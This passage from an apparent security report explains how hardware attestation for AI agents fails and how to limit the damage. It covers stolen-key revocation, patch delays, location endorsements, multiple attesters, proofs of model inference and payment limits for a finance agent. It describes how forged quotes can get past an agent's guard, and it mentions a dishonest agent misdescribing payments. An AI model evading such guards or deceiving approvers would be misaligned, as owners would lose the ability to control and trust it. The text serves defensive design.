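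### Revoking one stolen key

Once someone has identified a stolen key, Intel can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. It did this for the key used by the TEE.fail researchers' bot, and told verifiers to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. A verifier that had updated its list just before then, and waited the 30 days Intel allows before updating again, could have accepted the bot's quotes until 9 December.

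Intel knew about this key because the researchers had published the bot. A thief would keep quiet, so the case shows that revocation works once Intel knows a key is compromised, but not that Intel could detect a key stolen in secret. Intel asks anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to report it.

Revocation also leaves an honest owner with a server that can't attest. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asked which recovery methods Intel supports after such a leak and how long they take. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one possible step, a factory reset of SGX, which gives the platform a new identity. The reset doesn't change the memory encryption, so someone with the same access could steal the new key too.

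### Recovery from Fabricked

When a flaw affects every machine of a certain type, the manufacturer has to fix it and give verifiers a way to tell repaired machines from vulnerable ones, because revoking keys one at a time does not solve the problem. AMD could do both for Fabricked, the attack in which malicious boot firmware stops SEV-SNP from setting up its protections.

1. **Disclosure.** The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the details stayed confidential until April 2026. For those eight months, relying parties had no reason to distrust the affected machines.
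2. **New firmware.** AMD released updates, which each server's owner has to install. Shen and Qin describe two routes for AMD firmware in general: an update to the motherboard's flash memory, which takes effect at the next restart, and for some components a replacement while the server is running.
3. **New security version numbers.** Each updatable layer of AMD's trusted firmware has a number from 0 to 255. According to Shen and Qin, AMD raised these numbers when it fixed a group of flaws that includes Fabricked.
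4. **New certificates.** The processor derives a different signing key from the new numbers, and AMD's key service supplies a matching certificate.
5. **New verifier policy.** If vᵢ is the version of layer i and mᵢ the lowest version that the verifier allows, the verifier should accept a report only if vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every layer.
6. **Fresh attestation.** The verifier sends a new nonce and applies the new policy to the answer.
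7. **Replaced credentials.** The relying party cancels every credential that a vulnerable machine might have exposed and issues new ones.

The vulnerable machines remain trusted until the fifth step. Before then, a server with old firmware still has a working key and a valid certificate, so its owner can ignore the update and the server will still pass attestation.

A company should also cancel old credentials immediately but issue replacements only after the fresh attestation. If the finance agent's key service released a new bank credential before raising its minimum version, an attacker with an unpatched server could collect that one too. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a guide for companies that run AI models on protected hardware, includes a test for cancellation. Once a model's provider disables a key, decryption should fail at startup, so that the service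 doesn't run "with stale access".

The procedure relies on truthful version numbers, but someone who has stolen a Milan processor's root seed can make them up. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that no action seemed necessary, since the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. Disclosing the flaw doesn't make a stolen seed useless. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the fuses that hold the seed, which would require new hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a similar case from March 2026, in which a researcher extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. That key is also in hardware fuses, so Intel can't patch it.

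### What UpToDate means

Intel calls its version of this procedure trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. It begins when Intel publishes a new minimum level for the platform's components. A server is UpToDate if the version numbers in its certificate meet the newest level in the data the verifier consulted.

The UpToDate status describes the platform, not the program running on it, so a quote with nonsensical measurements could receive it. It covers only flaws that Intel has addressed through a recovery, so a server can be UpToDate even with an interposer attached.

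"Newest" also depends on the verifier's settings. Intel offers the reference data in an "early" and a "standard" release, and says the standard one follows 12 months later, possibly with one or more recoveries in between. Two honest verifiers can therefore give the same server different statuses on the same day. A relying party that sees only "UpToDate" can't tell which release the verifier used.

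A worse status does not mean that someone has attacked the machine. Intel calls such results relatively common after a recovery, because cloud providers need time to patch all their servers. A server can also remain out of date even after its owner follows the recovery procedure. For such cases, Intel's *Encountered Error* advises owners to update the motherboard's firmware and reset SGX.

### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

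A machine's attestation status can lag months behind public disclosure of a flaw. Intel disclosed two flaws on 9 August 2022. Two months later, van Schaik and colleagues found that affected machines still had the status TRUSTED, the equivalent of UpToDate in the system Intel used then. Intel had planned the recovery for no later than 7 March 2023. After the researchers contacted it, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but the recovery for popular servers and desktops did not come until January 2023.

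The researchers used the delay to attack the Secret Network blockchain. They bought a vulnerable server, registered it as a validator while Intel still trusted it, and extracted the master secret that protects every contract. They decrypted only their own transactions. Secret Network then stopped accepting machines with the flaw, but it could not easily change the secret. A new secret would have protected only future transactions, because anyone who had already copied the old one could still decrypt earlier ones.

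Part of the delay came from the motherboard makers, who distribute Intel's fixes. Van Schaik and colleagues searched updates from six manufacturers for fixes to six serious SGX flaws. The median time from disclosure to a fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, with 52 days for the typical manufacturer. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install one. They are also old and include many desktop machines, so large cloud providers may well be faster today.

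Slow updates pressure relying parties to be lenient. PowerDVD, a program for playing films, accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date, since few of its customers would update a motherboard to watch a disc. Researchers extracted the keys that protect the films. After each recovery, a company that hires outside agents must similarly choose between losing some suppliers for weeks and accepting attestation quotes from machines with a published flaw.

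### No new version for DDRop

For DDRop, AMD can't complete the second step of its procedure for Fabricked, because De Meulemeester and colleagues exploited a missing freshness check that firmware can't easily add. Verifiers therefore have no repaired version to require, and a server with the interposer reports the same version numbers as one without it.

| Attack | Software fix for existing machines | Can a verifier exclude vulnerable machines by version? | Effect of rejecting one processor's certificate |
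|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Yes | Yes, by raising the minimum | Unnecessary once the minimum is higher |
| Root seed theft | None that disables a stolen seed | No, the thief can claim any version | Stops forgeries in that processor's name |
| TEE.fail | No | No | Stops every copy of that key |
| DDRop | No | No | Stops that machine, if someone finds the interposer |

For the last two, relying parties can only reject machines they have reason to suspect, or accept only those in locations they trust. Removing a DDRop interposer should end the forgeries, but a later quote from the same server can't prove that anyone removed it.

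### Proofs checked offline

Revocation protects only users who check a current revocation list. A Proof-of-Guardrail user can check the signature, the measurement and the hash without consulting such a list. The TEE.fail bot came with a sample verification tool that contained an old list, and Intel warned that the bot's attestation quotes would still pass in that tool after the revocation.

Agents are especially exposed to this. One may run in a sandbox without internet access, or rely on a signed verdict that another agent obtained earlier. After a theft becomes public, a forged quote can remain useful for up to

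t_revoke + t_refresh + t_verdict

where the terms are the time until the manufacturer revokes the key, the longest time a verifier keeps an old list, and the lifetime of a verdict. For the TEE.fail bot, the first two add up to 42 days. If verdicts were valid for a week, an agent could still be accepting the forgery on day 49, and any credential it released might last longer.

The safest policy is to refuse when the list is missing or too old. NVIDIA's tests require attestation to fail in this case, before the key service has released anything. But an outage at Intel or AWS could then stop every agent that needs a new credential, so developers are tempted to let the check pass when it returns an error. If they do, an attacker could get past the check by blocking the verifier's connection.

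Caching can also undo a revocation. A researcher's bug report on Immunefi, a platform for reporting flaws in blockchain software, describes a system that registers Nitro enclaves. According to the report, the system's revocation check passes when it hits an error, and after an operator manually revokes a certificate, the next successful verification marks it as trusted again. This is one researcher's account, but other systems can face the same risk. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a verifier that caches attestation keys it has already checked so that it can check them faster next time. Any such design has to remove a key from the cache as soon as someone revokes it.

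An agent without internet access could ask the other side to send a recent revocation list with the proof. Intel signs the list, so the sender can't alter it, but a dishonest sender would pick the oldest one the agent accepts. The agent therefore needs a reliable clock and a short limit on the list's age.

### Records from before the discovery

Revoking a key also raises doubts about everything it signed in the past. Suppose an auditor learns in June that someone has copied the key behind a year of TRACE records. Let c be the earliest time at which the theft could have happened, and τ a time by which an independent party had already seen a particular record. The thief can't have forged that record if

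τ < c.

The date inside the record can't serve as τ because the thief can backdate it, but a public log like the one Figuera proposes would supply τ.

Finding c may be harder than finding τ, because a key can be stolen without leaving a trace. In a large data centre, maintenance logs might show when anyone last opened the server's case. If the server is in the developer's home, c could be the day it arrived, and then no date from an outside source would be early enough to clear any of its records of suspicion.

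AMD's versioned keys don't solve this problem, because newer firmware can compute the keys of older versions. According to Shen and Qin, AMD intended this so that an updated machine could still attest at an earlier level. An attacker who breaks this year's firmware could therefore sign a report with last year's key, and the report would match the version an auditor expects in an old record.

A simple rule that rejected every record signed with a revoked key would discard true records too. A dishonest developer could exploit this rule by leaking their own key, so that an accurate record of the guard blocking a fraudulent payment no longer counted as evidence. Accepting records that an outside source had dated before the leak would prevent this. The date wouldn't show that a record was true, because the developer already had the key and could have sent a false entry to the public log on the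 day of the payment.

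## Which designs need less trust in any single attester?

Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. Until then, the damage depends on the system's design. A relying party can ask for evidence that one attester couldn't produce alone, check the agent's work directly, or limit what a valid quote gives access to. All of these have drawbacks, and most shift trust to another party rather than remove it.

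### Tying the quote to a data centre

A dishonest developer can attack a server at home because nobody is watching. The attack would be much less useful if users could insist on a server inside a large cloud provider's building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a way to prove that a server is in such a building.

DCEA combines evidence from two sources. An ordinary TDX quote, backed by Intel's certificates, authenticates the confidential virtual machine. The cloud provider vouches for the server by signing the certificate of its TPM, the chip that records what the server loads at startup. Requiring both isn't enough, because a dishonest host could run the virtual machine at home and forward every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. Both pieces of evidence would be genuine but come from different machines.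 The researchers call this a mix-and-match attack.

To prevent it, they link the two sources. On a rented physical server, where the customer installs the host software, the process works as follows:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host's software, including a virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
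3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, receives both quotes and checks both certificate chains. It also checks that the hash in the TDX report matches the key behind the TPM quote, and that the two quotes agree about how the virtual machine started.

If the host uses a TPM quote from another server, the keys won't match. If it installs an altered virtual TPM, the measurements change and the signing key stops working. Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so the verifier relies on the provider's certificate to identify the server.

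An ordinary confidential virtual machine can use a simpler version, but the cloud provider then runs the virtual TPM, so the user has to trust the provider's software as well as the physical security of its data center.

On Google Cloud, the checks take about 0.6 seconds, including 0.3 for the virtual TPM's quote and 0.05 for the TDX quote. On the researchers' own server, the TDX quote alone took 1.1 seconds. The limited choice of hardware matters more than the delay. Of the five cloud providers Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google fully supported both versions of DCEA. AMD's SEV-SNP can't use DCEA yet because it doesn't record measurements after launch the way TDX does.

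DCEA assumes that the provider certifies only TPMs in its own buildings and doesn't attack its own servers. It argues that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from an attack than it could gain. That is plausible when the provider is Google and the target is an unrelated customer's chatbot. But if the provider is the suspect, the processor and the TPM aren't independent sources of evidence, because someone who can open the server's case can reach both.

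The researchers also proved that an attacker who controls all the host's software can't fake the location. The proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, so it doesn't cover a developer who has a stolen Intel key. That developer might rent an honest cloud server and write the hash of the server's TPM key into a forged TDX quote. A verifier could catch this by also checking which processor the quote came from.

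### Lists of approved processors

Intel's certificate for a platform's key identifies the platform, so a thief who steals the key can sign only as the server it came from. In an earlier paper, Rezabek and colleagues proposed that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their processors, so that users can look up the identifier in a quote. A key stolen from a server at home would then be useless, because that server isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users approve individual processors they know are in secure places.

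*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a standard form for such a list, which Intel is developing. A POE is a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or a cloud provider signs it, not Intel, and the signer may be a different organisation from the owner. A developer could therefore sign a well-formed POE for a server at home. Under the draft, relying parties decide whose signatures they trust.

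A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry for cases where the operator can't or won't sign anything. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular processor. The project planned to add TPM evidence and continuous monitoring but had not yet put either into use.

| Method | Who vouches | What they vouch for | Progress |
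|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through its TPM certificates | The server, and the host software that the TPM measures | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| POE | Any signer that the relying party trusts | The platform's owner | Internet-Draft and early tools |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Human witnesses | A provider's control of the processor | Basic level in use |
| User's own list | The user | Individual processors | Several blockchain projects are building such checks |

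The tools for POE are at an early stage. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they hadn't shipped. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announces the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers.

The main objection to all these lists is that a processor's identifier shows which processor signed a quote but reveals little about who has handled it. Someone could have extracted its key before it was listed, or fitted an interposer afterwards. If the provider factory-resets every server on arrival and endorses only its new identity, a key stolen earlier no longer matches the list. A reset doesn't help with an interposer that is still attached.

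A dishonest data-centre operator could also move a listed server elsewhere, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in a 2026 follow-up, *Mind the Gap*. The server would keep passing until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. DCEA has the same weakness, since the TPM would move with the server. Intel's tool gives a POE a default lifetime of five years, so a server moved after a month could keep passing for almost five more years. The draft provides no way to revoke a single POE, although a signer can revoke the certificate behind a whole batch. Bronk and colleagues advise signers to choose shorter lifetimes.

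Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach conclude that POE may be enough in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns and manages the servers. DCEA offers more assurance when the user distrusts the owner of the host's software, because it also checks the hypervisor. The finance agent's developer says it runs in a large cloud, and a short-lived POE from that provider would expose a lie about the location with little overhead.

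### Asking several attesters

A company could run three copies of the guard on three machines and let a payment through only if all of them approve it. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers have compromised each machine's attester with probability 0.1. If the compromises are independent, then

P(all three) = 0.1³ = 0.001

P(at least two) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Now suppose that there is also a probability of 0.05 that a shared cause, such as a flaw common to all three, compromises every attester at once. Then

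P(all three) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

The shared cause makes a complete failure about 51 times as likely. Adding attesters barely helps, because the probability of complete failure can never fall below 0.05.

Using processors from both Intel and AMD does not solve this. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both, because the two companies' memory encryption shares the weaknesses that these attacks exploit. An attacker who has learned to build an interposer for one already has much of what they need to attack the other.

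The two manufacturers aren't equally exposed, however, because neither attack has produced a forged AMD report. For now, an attacker would probably need two different attacks to forge evidence from both, so mixing manufacturers is still useful.

The machines also need different owners. If the dishonest developer owns all three, one decision to cheat can compromise them all, whatever processors they contain. They need different verifiers too, because isolating the code that reads evidence doesn't protect against the verifier's operator. Three identical copies of the guard will also make the same mistakes.

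The attesters also have to vouch for the same fact. In Omega, AMD's evidence covers the virtual machine and NVIDIA's covers the graphics processor, so neither would show that the other was false.

#### What agreement costs

Requiring all three machines to agree makes the system less reliable. If each machine works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available about 97% of the time (0.99³). A company that accepts any two out of three gets much better availability but weaker security.

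| Rule | Probability of a false approval, independent attesters | With the shared cause | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attester | 0.1 | 0.145 | 7.2 hours |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.051 | 21.4 hours |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | 0.077 | 13 minutes |

With the shared cause, requiring all three machines to approve is only slightly safer than requiring any two, but the downtime is about 100 times as long. Requiring all three also lets one compromised machine block every payment by refusing approval. Outages can have shared causes too. If Intel revokes a group of certificates, all the Intel machines may stop attesting on the same day.

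Comparing three agents would be difficult because language models often answer differently each time. It is easier to have one agent propose a payment and three guards allow or refuse it.

Using several attesters can make confidentiality worse. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but every operator that holds a secret adds another way for it to leak. If all three machines see the payroll, the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, compared with 0.1 for a single machine. Multi-party computation, which splits data so that no single machine can read it, avoids this but adds delay and network traffic.

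### Checking the computation

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to trust the machine that produced it. The simplest check is to run the model again with the same input. Someone who already has the reply can check all its tokens (the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes) in one pass instead of generating them one by one, so the check should take no more computing time than the original run, and often less. But the checker needs the model's weights and everything the agent read, which rules out outsiders when the model is closed or the data is private.

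Reruns don't always match, even when everyone is honest. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that results can change with the software, the number of requests processed together or the order in which the processor adds numbers. A change in one token can then change the rest of the reply. One remedy is to compare the model's internal values and accept small differences. The check then becomes statistical, and a dishonest operator may be able to keep changes within the tolerance.

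Checking only some replies saves money. If an auditor reruns a random 5% and the operator has falsified 50, the probability of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

That would deter an operator who wants to keep its customers. It wouldn't recover a payment, because the auditor would probably find the false reply only after the money had gone. Reproducible tests of an agent's general abilities don't help with this either, because they don't check individual replies.

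#### Proofs that anyone can verify

A cryptographic proof lets a user check the computation without repeating it. The model's publisher first releases a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights W. The operator then proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the input, r the seed for random choices, y the output and F the procedure for running the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the secret parts, which can include the weights.

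Solberg's system, Sable, uses a method called sumcheck. The prover turns parts of the computation, such as the multiplication of two matrices, into claims of the form

Σ g(x) = c

where g is a polynomial and the sum covers every combination of n zeros and ones. Adding up all 2ⁿ terms would mean repeating much of the work. Instead, the verifier replaces one variable in each round with a random number, and the prover has to answer consistently. After n rounds, the verifier needs the value of g at only one random point. If g has degree at most d in each variable and there are N possible random numbers, a false claim survives with probability at most nd/N. Sable chooses from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a cheat has essentially no chance of getting lucky.

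This guarantee doesn't depend on a chip maker or on where the server is. The user still has to get the commitment from a trustworthy source, much as an attestation verifier needs reference values. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights.

#### What a proof costs

| Source | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* (2025), citing Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 1 token | About 2,646 s |
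| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), testing an older system called zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Small to Large | 16 tokens | 104 to 526 s on 32 CPU threads |
| Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3-0.6B | One test proof | 450 s on a GPU |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU |

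The researchers used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table isn't a ranking, but it does show that proving times vary enormously. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof of about 800 seconds for every token. Solberg instead proves all the positions in a finished text together.

Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving 50 such calls for one agent task would take about 77 minutes on one GPU and cost $3.20, which is affordable for an audit but too slow for a conversation.

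Each of Sable's 4,096-token proofs is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to make the result exactly repeatable, and the altered model's preferred next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so Sable suits only open models.

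Other systems do hide the weights. Solberg, who built a competing system, reports that Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. But by default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a passage of text. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to work with commercial models as companies already run them, but the proof that its fastest version keeps everything secret is unfinished.

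A faster option is to check only part of a model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that commits to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss a small alteration off that path.

#### False inputs and private data

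Neither a rerun nor a proof shows that the input x was true. If a criminal sends the finance agent a fake invoice for $48,000, even an uncompromised model may recommend paying it, and a rerun will give the same recommendation. A proof will correctly show that the model gave this answer to this invoice. The same applies to a false web page or a tool output that the operator altered before passing it to the model. Someone has to check the invoice against an independent source, such as the supplier or an earlier order.

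The proof also covers only what the model wrote. Showing that the agent made the recommended payment and no others requires the bank's records.

These methods also don't keep the company's data from the operator. A zero-knowledge proof limits what the verifier learns, but the operator who creates it can still read the payroll. A rerun gives a copy of the data to another party as well. A company that mainly wants secrecy still needs to use a TEE or multi-party computation, or run the agent itself.

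### Letting a valid attestation unlock less

A relying party can also assume that some attestations will be false and limit the access that any attestation grants. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every blockchain network that published a response to the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks either already required more than a valid quote from new members or began to do so. Secret Network, for example, now automatically admits servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because Microsoft also vouches for them, but other servers need approval.

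For the finance agent, the key service could issue a credential that expires after a day. This doesn't stop an attacker whose forged quotes still work, because they can ask for a new credential every morning. It limits the damage after the key service stops accepting the quotes. Suppose the bank allows at most n payments a day of up to m dollars each. If the key service rejects the forgeries after D days and the last credential remains valid for another T days, the loss is at most

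m × n × (D + T).

With four payments a day of up to $5,000 each, three days until rejection and a one-day credential, the company can lose at most $80,000. With a 90-day credential that nobody cancels, it can lose up to $1.86 million, or the account balance if that is smaller. Shortening the credential from a day to an hour would reduce the maximum loss only from $80,000 to about $61,000, because most of the loss would occur before anyone noticed the forgery, so lowering the payment limits would then help more.

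The bank has to enforce these limits itself, because a developer who fakes the guard's attestation can remove any limits in the guard. The bank also needs a limit on the daily total, since an attacker can split $48,000 into ten payments of $4,800. Restricting payments to known suppliers makes theft harder still, as long as the agent can't add suppliers to the list.

Before making a payment that the company can't reverse, the bank could ask the owner directly for approval. The bank's request should show the actual amount and recipient, because a dishonest agent could describe a different payment. The owner should approve it on a device that the agent can't control. Approvals take time and attention, and an owner who receives 50 requests a day may stop reading them. Requiring approval only for large payments and new recipients keeps the number manageable.

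A company can also combine this with the other methods. It might let an agent with an ordinary quote read one invoice, require a cloud provider's endorsement before the agent can make small payments, and ask the owner to approve payments above $5,000. Since those larger payments already wait for the owner, they could also wait 90 seconds for a proof of the guard model's verdict, which would be too slow to do for every message.

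Limits on actions don't protect secrets, so the company also has to withhold data that the agent doesn't need, as SecureClaw does with its references. But an agent that prepares the payroll has to see the salaries, so some exposure remains.

All this assumes that the bank enforces the rules, that the owner's device is secure, and that the company has correctly identified the irreversible steps. A deleted file or an email to a customer may be as hard to undo as a payment. The company also gives up some of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

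### Which failure each approach addresses

In the table, "attesters" means several attesters under separate control, and "checking" means a rerun or a cryptographic proof of the model's output.

| Failure | Location evidence | Several attesters | Checking | Unlocking less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer forges quotes with a key from a server at home | Prevents it if the verifier checks an accurate list of processors | Helps if the developer doesn't control the others | Exposes a false model output | Limits the loss |
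| Data-centre staff tamper with a server | Doesn't help | Helps if the other machines are elsewhere | Exposes a false model output | Limits the loss |
| One manufacturer's processors have a flaw | Helps only if the attack changes software that the TPM measures | Helps if other manufacturers don't share the flaw | Exposes a false model output | Limits the loss |
| The operator reads private data | Rules out a server at home | Makes it worse if each machine sees the data | Doesn't help | Protects only data that the company withholds |
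| The approved guard makes a mistake | Doesn't help | Helps if the guards are different | Doesn't help, because the mistake is repeatable | Limits the loss |
| An invoice or web page is false | Doesn't help | Doesn't help if all the guards rely on it | Doesn't help | Limits the loss |
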